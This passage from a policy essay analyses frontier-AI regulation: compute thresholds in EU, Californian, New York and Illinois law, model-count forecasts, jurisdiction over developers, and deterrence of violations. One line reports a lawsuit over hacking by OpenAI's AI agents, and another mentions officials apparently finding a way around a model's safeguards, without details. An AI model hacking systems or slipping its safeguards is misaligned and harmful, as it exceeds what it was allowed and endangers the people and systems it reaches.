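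New York's RAISE Act originally used a cost threshold. According to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill that legislators passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. These included models that used more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute, as well as models made from them by distillation (training one model on another's outputs) with more than $5 million of compute. A cost threshold shifts with chip prices, since $100 million buys more compute as chips improve and less when rental prices rise, as they did in 2026.

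Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's two figures and has no distillation clause. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that fewer companies now count as large. The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research. It takes effect in January 2027. Large frontier developers will have to file a statement with a new state office and contribute to the office's running costs. The office will publish a list of those that have filed, which will show which companies are regulated much more closely than any count of AI companies does.

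Illinois adopted both figures in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act's main addition is a yearly independent audit of each large frontier developer, starting in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate those models in these states and across the country.

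| Law | Who has duties | Who has heavier duties | Who can change the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Those with revenue over $500 million | Legislature, with yearly official advice due from January 2027 |
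| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Legislature, with yearly official advice from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Legislature, with yearly official advice due by January 2029 |

Public estimates suggest that the heavier duties in the three states would apply to perhaps five to ten companies today, but this is a guess because it depends on undisclosed compute figures.

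### Forecasting how many models will pass

A fixed threshold covers more firms over time because training runs keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will pass various thresholds by the end of 2028. It includes 10^26 FLOP because the Biden administration had used that threshold in export rules. The Trump administration dropped those rules in May 2025, but the three state laws have since made the threshold important again.

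The forecast rests on Epoch's database of notable models, which includes models that are expensive, widely used, highly cited, historically important or the best at some task. Kumar and Manning fitted their method to 296 of them, from 2017 to 2023, and proceeded in four steps:

1. They projected the world's total compute for AI. Training compute in the database had grown 6.3-fold a year, while a separate analysis of chips and data centres gave growth of 3.4-fold for all AI work. They gave the second figure three times the weight of the first, which comes to about 4.1-fold a year, and they admit that this weighting is subjective.
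2. They split off the part that goes into training models for release: 40 per cent in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the two years after. Public estimates of this share vary widely, and one model from Epoch puts it at 90 per cent for 2024.
3. They divided the training compute among models by size. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90 per cent of it, and models between a tenth and a hundredth of the largest took about 9 per cent. They assumed that this pattern would continue.
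4. They assumed a share of all training compute for the largest run, which fixes its size and therefore the size of everything measured against it. They then drew models at random in each size band until the band's compute ran out, and counted those above each threshold.

The share of compute that the last step assumes for the largest training run limits how many firms can work at that scale. If the largest run uses 50 per cent of a year's training compute, only one more run of that size is possible, so there can be at most two such developers. If it uses 5 per cent, there is enough compute for twenty runs and, in principle, twenty developers. The real number will be lower, since smaller models use some of the compute and one developer may train several large models.

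The largest model's share of a year's training compute has varied a lot. GPT-3 accounted for 46 per cent of the training compute in the database for 2020, Google's Minerva for 15 per cent in 2022, and the largest model of 2024 for about 10 per cent. For 2025 to 2028, Kumar and Manning let the share vary between roughly 5 and 50 per cent, giving more weight to low values because they expected more developers to reach the frontier.

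They ran the model a thousand times. The table gives the median, with the 90 per cent interval in brackets:

| Test | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by end of year | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by end of year | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP, total by end of year | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
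| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and the 15 near the frontier are not directly comparable, because the first figure is a running total and the second covers one year. On the median path, about 48 new models would pass 10^25 FLOP in 2028. That is still about three times as many as the 15 near the frontier, and the annual number grows every year.

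The steadiness of the bottom row follows almost directly from the assumptions. Models within a factor of ten of the largest share about 90 per cent of the training compute. If their sizes spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average one is about 0.39 times the size of the largest. With *s* for the largest run's share of all training compute, the number of such models is roughly

0.9 / (0.39 × *s*)

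and total compute has dropped out. With *s* at 16 per cent, near the middle of the assumed range, the formula gives about 14 models, whether the world spends 10^27 or 10^30 FLOP on training. The forecast is stable because Kumar and Manning assume no trend in *s* after 2025. The real number was less steady in the past, at 7 in 2020 and 19 in 2021.

As a check, they used the method to reproduce the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every true count fell within its 90 per cent interval. They had fitted the method to data that included those years, so this check supports it less than a test on new data would.

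A month later Epoch AI published its own projection. It estimated the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, and then placed the year's other models below it according to the historical pattern. Its median projection was 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and over 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning projected 7, 24 and 47 for the first three dates. The forecasts are close at first and then diverge. Since both draw on the same database, their early agreement is not independent confirmation. Epoch's range for 2030 runs from about 60 models, if investment stalls, to more than 500, if investment booms and more developers share in it.

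Early evidence fits the forecasts. By mid-2025 Epoch had listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, about halfway between Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2024 (23) and the end of 2025 (45). But there are too few compute estimates for 2026 for outsiders to tell whether the total will reach 77. There is some reason to expect slower growth above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is only about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which suggests that a leading developer may use much of its extra computing power for something other than bigger training runs.

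### From models to firms

A law that applies to 165 models would regulate fewer than 165 companies, because some companies develop several models. The 33 models on Epoch's list came from 12 developers, an average of 2.75 each. At the same ratio, 165 models would come from 60 developers, and the 81 models above 10^26 FLOP would come from about 29. Both estimates are probably too high, because the established companies release new models every year and the average will rise if they continue. Neither forecast covers the number of developers, which Epoch names as a subject for further work.

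The number of models a law covers also differs from the number in a database. Neither the EU nor the American states regulate a model that its developer trains and offers only in China, so the forecasts overestimate the number of regulated models. The overestimate is larger if the EU's rules for general-purpose models do not cover large image and video generators, which is unclear. But the forecasts also leave out companies that modify someone else's model, and these companies can acquire duties of their own in the EU. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3, while California requires a new report for each substantially modified version of a frontier model.

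A regulator's work depends on both the number of companies and the number of models. In California, a large frontier developer must write one risk plan for the whole company and a report for every new frontier model. It must also review the plan every year. If five companies release twice as many models, the state has twice as many reports to read but the same number of plans.

### Small developers with capable models, and large firms that experiment

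Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. SB 53 seeks to implement that report, according to the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The experts advised against tests based on a company's general size. They cited DeepSeek as a small firm with a very influential model, and noted that even OpenAI and Anthropic can look small by measures such as headcount. They also warned that a size test would cover huge companies from other industries that are only exploring AI.

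Three cases show how the tests work, assuming each firm does business where the law applies. DeepSeek has a model close to GPT-5's level, but its V4-Pro was trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. Aramco, the Saudi oil company, has trained one model with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP. The third case is a hypothetical laboratory that has $2 billion from investors, has no sales, and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. By the earlier rental calculation, that training run would cost about $280 million.

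| Test | DeepSeek | Aramco | New laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | Outside, by 3 per cent | Inside | Inside |
| 10^26 FLOP | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| A tenth of the largest known run (5 × 10^25 FLOP) | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| Revenue over $500 million, alone | Probably outside | Inside | Outside |
| 10^26 FLOP and revenue over $500 million | Outside | Outside | Outside, with lighter duties only |
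| A model about as capable as GPT-5 | Inside | Outside | Depends on the model |

Revenue alone is a poor threshold because it covers Aramco and every large bank that has tried a chatbot, but misses two firms that a regulator concerned with dangerous capabilities would want to know about. California avoids the first problem by requiring a company to meet a compute threshold first, so its $500 million revenue threshold can only remove firms from the heavier duties. A new laboratory can still escape those duties because money from investors is not revenue. California's legislators were aware of this gap. The statute, reproduced by AGORA, includes their finding that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

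New York's original test would have classed the new laboratory as large based on its spending. It would not have covered a small firm that cheaply copied a leading model by distillation, because the test applied only to firms that had themselves spent $100 million on frontier models.

DeepSeek and GPT-5 are both problems for every compute test in the table. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. If that is right, California's duty to report on each frontier model would not have applied to GPT-5 even if SB 53 had been in force when OpenAI released it, though it was then among the most capable models in the world. The estimate may be too low, and developers know their true figures, but a compute test that misses such a model is close to a complete failure.

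Capability is the only test in the table that would cover DeepSeek but not Aramco. But nobody can measure a model's capability until the model exists, whereas a developer has to budget for compute in advance. It is hard to require a company to manage risks during training if it learns only afterwards that it was covered. People also disagree about which tests of dangerous capabilities to trust. The number of users becomes known even later, and the developer of an open-weight model may not know it. SB 53 directs the officials who review its definitions to favour tests that are simple, that a developer can apply before training starts, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, because outside estimates are too rough to settle a case as close as DeepSeek's.

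### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds, including Kumar and Manning, reply that a threshold is only meant to be a first filter. It identifies the models that deserve a closer look with little effort, and a regulator then decides, on better evidence, what to require. The California experts similarly thought that compute should not be used alone and worked best, if at all, as an initial screen.

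This defence works well for the EU AI Act, because the Commission can bring in a model below the threshold and a panel of scientists can alert it to one. DeepSeek could therefore still be covered despite V4-Pro's 3 per cent. The defence works less well for California, New York and Illinois, whose definitions give no official the power to designate a model below 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold alone is enough to exclude it.

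Governments can also update a threshold. In the EU, the Commission can do so itself. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. Illinois officials have until January 2029 to deliver their first recommendations. On Kumar and Manning's median path, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will rise from 24 to 81 in the two years between the Illinois law taking effect and that deadline.

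According to Kumar and Manning, governments can cope with such growth either by hiring more staff and lightening the duties for less risky models, or by narrowing the scope of the rules. A threshold set relative to the largest training run narrows the scope automatically, but it works only if the regulator knows how large that run is. It also releases a company from its duties whenever a rival does a much larger run, even though the company's own model is as dangerous as before. Kumar and Manning note that whether this is acceptable depends on whether the risk comes from a model's absolute capabilities or from its lead over other models.

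Better training methods make a compute threshold harder to set. According to Epoch AI, estimates of how fast these methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. At the slower rate, a developer in 2028 could match a 10^26 FLOP model from 2025 with about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. At the faster rate, it would need only 7 × 10^23. The new model would fall outside the three state laws at either rate, and below the EU's 10^25 threshold at the faster one. A legislature will have to lower its threshold over time to keep covering the same capabilities, but raise it to keep the number of regulated firms small.

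## Which states can reach which companies

A threshold determines which companies a law covers, but to enforce the law against one of them, a government needs something of the company's within its reach, such as its head office, computers, customers or suppliers. New York could define "frontier developer" to include a company in Hangzhou and still have no way to make it obey.

A state's jurisdiction is its authority to make and enforce rules. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes two main bases for it. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate what happens on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own nationals, including companies, even when they act abroad. Several states can therefore have a valid claim over the same company. Enforcing a claim is harder, because one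 country's police and bailiffs generally can't work in another.

### The company's home

A company's home state has the most power over it. It can fine the company, freeze its accounts, prosecute its directors and order it to change what it does in other countries. The United States and China both have laws that make their companies hand over data wherever they store it.

Most states probably have some AI company, but very few have a frontier developer. The thirteen developers that have trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP come from only four states, and the nine with the most capable models come from two, the United States and China.

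The US government made broad use of this power on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the company's account. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the weakness was too minor to justify recalling a product.

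Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. A letter from one government had left customers around the world without a product for eighteen days, which no other state could have done to Anthropic.

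Moving abroad does little to put a company beyond its home state's reach if its founders, staff or technology still have ties there. Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. When Meta agreed to buy it that December, China's commerce ministry still announced a review of the deal.

### Staff and data centres

A state that hosts a company's staff or machines can inspect or seize them, or cut off the electricity. Britain has this kind of power over Google DeepMind, although its parent company is American.

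Many states have some kind of data centre. Richardson and colleagues searched for projects in 193 countries up to the third quarter of 2024 and found 775 existing or planned ones in 123 countries outside the United States. They included national supercomputers and government clouds, many of which would be useless for training a frontier model. Far fewer states have large AI data centres, perhaps a few dozen, depending on what counts as large. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a census of the AI chips that cloud companies rent out, which sorted countries into three groups. Countries in the "Compute North" have enough chips to develop AI, those in the "Compute South" can mostly only run models that others have developed, and those in the "Compute Desert" have no meaningful capacity.

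Even a state with a large data centre may have to share control of it. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects that Richardson and colleagues found, but 48 per cent by value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share was 56 per cent by value. Chinese companies operated 5 per cent of all the projects by value, though the researchers think this is an underestimate. These figures are rough because the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity and could not identify any operator for projects worth 36 per cent of the total. But if the American share is roughly right, a government that pays for a "sovereign" data centre will often get one whose operator also has to obey the American government.

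A host state has far more power over the training of a model than over its later use. A company can escape that state's control by moving its work to a data centre in another country, but this is difficult in the middle of a training run, which may occupy thousands of chips for months. A finished model fits on a few disks, and the developer can copy it abroad within hours.

### Customers

Every state can set conditions for selling on its territory. The EU AI Act applies to a provider that places a model on the European market whether it is based in Paris or San Francisco, and the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

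A fine is harder to collect if the company has nothing in the EU and doesn't mind losing its customers there. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, €30.5 million. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. A state that can't collect a fine can still block the product, as Italy's data protection authority did with DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025 after the company claimed that European law did not apply to it. But people in Italy could still download the model's weights.

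How much influence this gives a state depends on how much revenue the company would lose by leaving. Leaving the EU would mean losing a market of about 450 million people, whereas a ban on ChatGPT in Tuvalu might have no noticeable effect on OpenAI's revenue. Small states can gain influence by acting together, as the EU's smaller members do. They can also regulate organizations that deploy AI on their territory, since a hospital can't move abroad to avoid a rule about how it uses AI on patients. This is the only form of control over AI that practically every state has, but it doesn't affect how people use the same model in other countries.

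### Chips and cloud services

A state can also influence a company through its suppliers. At least five states can restrict the supply of something that frontier developers need: the United States (chip design and cloud services), Taiwan (chip manufacturing), the Netherlands (lithography machines), South Korea (memory) and China (gallium). The United States has used this power most. It also claims authority over many chips made in Taiwan, because their makers rely on American technology.

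Since November 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, has required a licence for advanced AI chips based on who is buying them as well as where they are going. In May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that the requirement applies to any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. This includes subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates (Mondaq, 2026). BIS issued the guidance because of doubts about whether Chinese firms had been buying restricted chips through such subsidiaries, according to Quartz (2026).

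Companies could also get around the 2023 rule by renting the chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rented capacity abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026, as cited in Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. BIS moved to close this loophole on 16 November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the new rule requires a seller to get a licence before supplying any data centre in the world that will give companies from the embargoed countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Data centres must also find out who owns their customers.

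By the earlier training-cost arithmetic, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 750 H100s about thirteen months, so the threshold is low enough to hinder frontier training. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. A Chinese company could perhaps still rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected places, enough to serve many customers but awkward for a single large training run.

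The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would pass chips on, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) records that the four Asian countries all have AI data centres or plans for them. Their ambitions now depend partly on American licensing decisions.

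Controls on supply can slow a company down, but they are a poor way to make it behave more safely. Having fewer chips gives a Chinese laboratory no added reason to test its models. The supplier's state can, however, attach conditions to its licences. A United States rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires buyers of certain chips in China to screen remote users. Such conditions give the seller's government some influence over firms it could never inspect. They can also provoke retaliation. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the new chip rule, and China's suspension of its ban on gallium exports to the United States was due to expire in late November 2026.

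### Treaties

A state that cannot reach a company itself can ask another state to act. Under a mutual legal assistance treaty, for example, Dutch prosecutors can ask American ones to obtain a company's records. A treaty on AI could go further and require each party to license or inspect its domestic developers, but no treaty in force does this. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, lets each party either apply the convention's obligations to private companies or deal with those companies by other means.

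A company can escape a treaty by working from a state that has not joined, so a treaty with many parties may still reach few companies. If every state except the United States and China ratified one, only two of the thirteen developers that have trained a model using more than 10^25 FLOP, Mistral and Aramco, would be based in states that had joined.

### Three firms compared

Three imaginary companies will serve as examples. The first is an American frontier developer with offices in London and Dublin and customers around the world. The second is a Chinese developer that has all its staff and money in China, runs an app and publishes its models' weights. The third is a firm of ten people in Nairobi that has modified one of the Chinese developer's models to answer medical questions. It rents American cloud services and sells to clinics in Kenya and Germany.

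| | American frontier developer | Chinese open-weight developer | Firm in Nairobi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can order it to stop altogether | United States | China | Kenya |
| Who can demand documents and expect to get them | United States, Britain, the EU and other large markets | China | Kenya; the United States, for records held by the cloud company |
| Who can fine it and collect | The same, and any state where it has assets | China | Kenya |
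| Who can do little more than block its product | Most other states | All other states, and only the app, since copies of the weights remain | Germany and other states where it sells |

Each company has just one state that can stop it altogether, but only the United States has some power over all three. It could come close to stopping the Nairobi firm by ordering the cloud company to drop it as a customer. The firm would then have to find another host, perhaps a Chinese one. The United States can also make it harder for the Chinese developer to get chips for its next model.

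Kenya has full legal power over the third firm, but its officials can't use that power unless they know the firm exists. Germany could write to the firm, threaten a fine and tell German clinics to stop using the product. The last would probably work best.

### The Brussels effect

Companies sometimes follow a government's rules in places where it has no power. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect, after the EU's influence on products and laws elsewhere. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) asked whether the AI Act, then a draft, would have this effect. They distinguished two forms of it. In the de facto form, companies sell their EU-compliant products in other countries too, and in the de jure form, other governments adopt similar laws. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has had both effects.

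They give five conditions that make the de facto form more likely:

- The EU market is large enough that companies would rather comply than leave, and the same companies also sell elsewhere.
- EU rules are stricter than other countries' rules in at least some respects, since otherwise there is nothing to spread.
- The EU has the expertise to write and enforce workable rules.
- Demand is fairly inelastic, meaning that customers keep buying even if compliance makes the product dearer or somewhat worse.
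- Making two versions costs more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected the effect for products such as medical devices and some systems for managing workers. They thought it less likely for credit scoring, where markets tend to be regional, and possible for general-purpose models.

For frontier models, the last condition seems to matter most. A developer that tests a model for dangerous capabilities to satisfy the EU has also tested the model it sells in Japan. A rule about what users may see is different, because a company can easily vary its interface by country. A company can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld its models that handle images as well as text from EU users, citing regulatory uncertainty.

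Anthropic's response to the June order is a similar case. The United States had restricted only foreigners, but Americans lost access too because sorting customers by nationality at short notice would have been very hard. Siegmann and Anderljung had thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because they did not expect American law to be stricter than the EU's, but in this case an American order was stricter.

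Governments may copy EU law because they think it is well made, because the EU promotes it or makes it a condition of trade, or because companies that already comply have less reason to object. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, singles out "high-impact" AI much as the EU singles out high-risk systems. Siegmann and Anderljung also raised the possibility of a "California effect" within the United States. New York and Illinois have since adopted California's two thresholds, but the federal government has not.

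### Competition for companies

Regulatory competition works in the opposite direction. A government that hopes to attract AI companies, or fears losing the ones it has, may loosen its rules, and others may follow to keep up. This is a real danger for rules that apply only to companies based in the country, but less of a danger for rules on sales, because a French company that moves to Dubai still has to obey the AI Act if it wants to sell in France.

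Small firms can move most easily. A ten-person company that works on laptops can leave Nairobi in a week, while a frontier developer has thousands of staff, contracts for enormous data centres and a home government that would probably try to stop it from leaving. But a large company may not need to move if threatening to leave is enough to change the law.

The American states provide evidence for both views. New York changed its thresholds to match California's, as one would expect if states compete for companies, though it may equally have wanted to spare them two sets of definitions. The yearly audits in Illinois are evidence against such competition. California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and evidently does not expect them all to leave. It was the first of the three states to legislate and, according to CyberScoop, has since sued OpenAI over hacking by its AI agents.

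A company's home state can also put pressure on foreign regulators on its behalf. When the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business in September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation. In December, after a smaller fine on Elon Musk's platform X, the US Trade Representative named European companies, including Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in return. These fines came under competition and platform law, but the Commission would have to expect a similar reaction if it used its legal power under the AI Act to impose a large fine on an American developer.

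### An agreement between two states

If only a home state can stop a developer altogether, and two states are home to nearly all the frontier developers that matter, then an agreement between those two states could cover most frontier development. On this view, counting 200 states is as misleading as counting tens of thousands of companies, and negotiators should start with two governments and a dozen firms.

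In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular discussions of AI's risks and benefits (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council calls them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

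Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi called for AI to remain always under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

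Nothing announced so far obliges either government to make a company do anything. The new chip rule came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the dispute over chips was still open when the meeting ended. An agreement between only two parties is simpler to negotiate, but either can end it by leaving.

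Other states would have no say in such an agreement, although a cyberattack or an epidemic that someone started with the help of AI could easily reach them. Decisions made elsewhere could also cut off their access to models and chips, as happened to Anthropic's foreign customers in June and may now happen to chip buyers in Malaysia and Brazil. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) noted that the governments trying to shape who has computing power were mostly a handful in the Global North. Defenders of a two-state agreement can reply that the other states have no veto over frontier development today either, and would be safer with an agreement than without one. That is a fair reply on safety, but it does not help a state whose main worry is that the two will keep the best models for themselves.

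The agreement would also not cover companies in other countries that reach the same capabilities later. Mistral and Aramco are already outside it. In the earlier example, the cost of matching a $100 million model fell to $4.6 million in four years. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent about a thousand H100s for three months, which companies in dozens of countries could afford. The United States could refuse chips to a newcomer that needed tens of thousands of them to train at the frontier. Finding and stopping every buyer of a thousand chips would be much harder, and the Nairobi firm needs far fewer. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could therefore hold back a dangerous capability for the few years when only American and Chinese companies have it. After that, the two governments would need the help of the states where the newcomers are.

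## How the number of firms affects detection and deterrence

A government with full legal power over a company still has to find out when the company breaks a rule. Inspectors have limited time, so each additional firm lowers the chance that they will visit any given one.

### Inspections and fines

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that paper, assumed that people break a law when they expect to do better by breaking it than by using their time and money in other ways. Let *g* be the gain from an offence, *p* the chance of getting caught and *f* the penalty. An offender who keeps the gain even when caught, and who cares only about the average result, expects to lose *p* × *f*. The rule therefore deters when

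*p* × *f* > *g*

If a regulator can carry out *K* full reviews a year and picks firms at random from a regulated population of *N*, each firm's chance of review in a given year is *K*/*N*. The table below sets *K* at 12 for illustration, not as an estimate of any real agency's capacity. It also assumes that a review finds any violation and that the fine is 3 per cent of turnover, the EU AI Act's maximum for general-purpose models.

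| Firms under the rule | Chance of a review each year | Largest gain deterred, as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100% | 3% |
| 60 | 20% | 0.6% |
| 5,862 (the British count of AI companies) | 0.2% | 0.006% |

The average British micro firm earns about £120,000 a year from AI. If that is its whole turnover, the rule in the last row deters it only from violations worth less than about £7, so it would not deter the firm from skipping an afternoon of safety testing, which would save more.

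Changing the assumptions changes these figures, but mostly not by enough to help deterrence. If reviews find only half of all violations, every figure in the last column halves. According to the legal website FindLaw, only some versions of the theory let the offender keep part of the gain after conviction. If the regulator confiscates the whole gain and also imposes the fine, the largest gain deterred becomes *p* × *f* / (1 − *p*). With 60 firms it rises from 0.6 to 0.75 per cent of turnover, and with 5,862 it hardly changes.

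The regulator could try a much larger fine. Becker shows that if offenders care only about the average result, deterrence depends only on the product of *p* and *f*. Catching people costs money, while a fine moves money from one party to another, so the cheapest policy is to catch very few offenders and fine them heavily. But to deter a gain of 3 per cent of turnover among 5,862 firms, the fine would have to be nearly fifteen times a firm's yearly turnover. Few firms could pay it, and if a fine of one year's turnover would already bankrupt a firm, a larger one would not deter it any further. Becker also notes that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is so severe. The studies he cites, of seven serious crimes in the United States, usually found that the likelihood of conviction had a larger effect than the severity of the punishment. These studies are weak evidence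 about companies because they covered crimes such as burglary and car theft.

A better answer is to increase *K*. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers about 30,000 medical products and 40,000 production and development sites. Fees it charges companies provided slightly more than half of its $4.6 billion budget for the safety of medical products in 2024. A regulator funded this way can grow with the industry and keep *K*/*N* roughly constant. But it may lack people who can do the reviews. About 15 per cent of Americans work in government, according to *Certified Safe*, but only about 5 per cent of those with a doctorate in AI do.

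The penalty for cheating can also exceed the fine. If every new model needed official approval, a developer caught cheating would face slower and stricter reviews of its next models, and could fall far behind its rivals within about a year. *Certified Safe* expects this to deter nearly all frontier developers. It acknowledges that Boeing tried to evade the rules when regulators certified the 737 MAX, but suggests that aircraft makers depend less on frequent new approvals. The threat is also weaker against a ten-person company that sells one product and doesn't plan to seek approval for another.

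### Harms that add up and harms that need only one firm

These figures matter differently for different harms. Some harms add up across firms. If a thousand recruitment tools with the same number of users all turn away older applicants, they do roughly a thousand times as much damage as one. A regulator that persuades 90 per cent of such firms to comply prevents about 90 per cent of the harm. Where firms differ in size, it can prevent more by starting with the biggest. In Britain, 320 large firms earn 85 per cent of AI revenue, so twelve reviews a year that start with the biggest firms can cover a larger share of the harm than *K*/*N*.

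For other harms a single violation is enough, for example if one developer releases a model that helps someone cause an epidemic. Let *q* be the chance that a given firm commits such a violation in a year, and *n* the number of firms able to. If the firms are equally dangerous and fail independently of each other, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If *q* is 2 per cent, an invented figure, the chance is about 10 per cent for 5 firms, 22 per cent for 12 and 87 per cent for 100. To keep the risk from 100 firms as low as that from 5, a regulator would have to cut *q* to about a twentieth of its value.

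Even with only five firms, the same formula gives a 64 per cent probability that at least one will fail within ten years if each has a 2 per cent risk of failure per year. Keeping the number of frontier developers at five would therefore tend to delay the first failure, but it would not make that yearly risk acceptable.

The effect of additional firms depends on how risky they are. Suppose that 95 of the 100 firms have a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent each, because their models are too weak to do much damage. The total risk is then 10.5 per cent, barely more than the risk from the five dangerous firms alone. Adding a single reckless firm with a 20 per cent risk to those five would raise their total from 10 to 28 per cent, a bigger increase than seven ordinary competitors would cause. A regulator who can find the reckless firm should worry about it first, however many firms there are.

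Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Hundreds of applications may run on the same base model, several developers may hire the same evaluator, and most rent computing power from a few cloud companies. If twelve firms each have a 2 per cent annual risk of a violation, and half of that risk comes from something they all share, the chance of at least one violation in a year falls from 22 to about 12 per cent, because the shared failures happen together instead of in different years. But each year there is also a 1 per cent chance that all twelve fail at once, which would almost never happen if the firms were independent.

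The shared component makes the world safer if one violation is already a catastrophe, and less safe if hospitals could cope with the failure of one diagnostic tool but not of twelve. It helps the regulator because one check of the component covers all twelve firms, provided that somebody knows they share it.

### The unilateralist's curse

Firms can also do harm without breaking a rule or being careless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and can each act alone. One of their examples is the design of the hydrogen bomb, which four governments are thought to have known in the late 1970s. All four kept it secret, but the staff of an American magazine pieced it together and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

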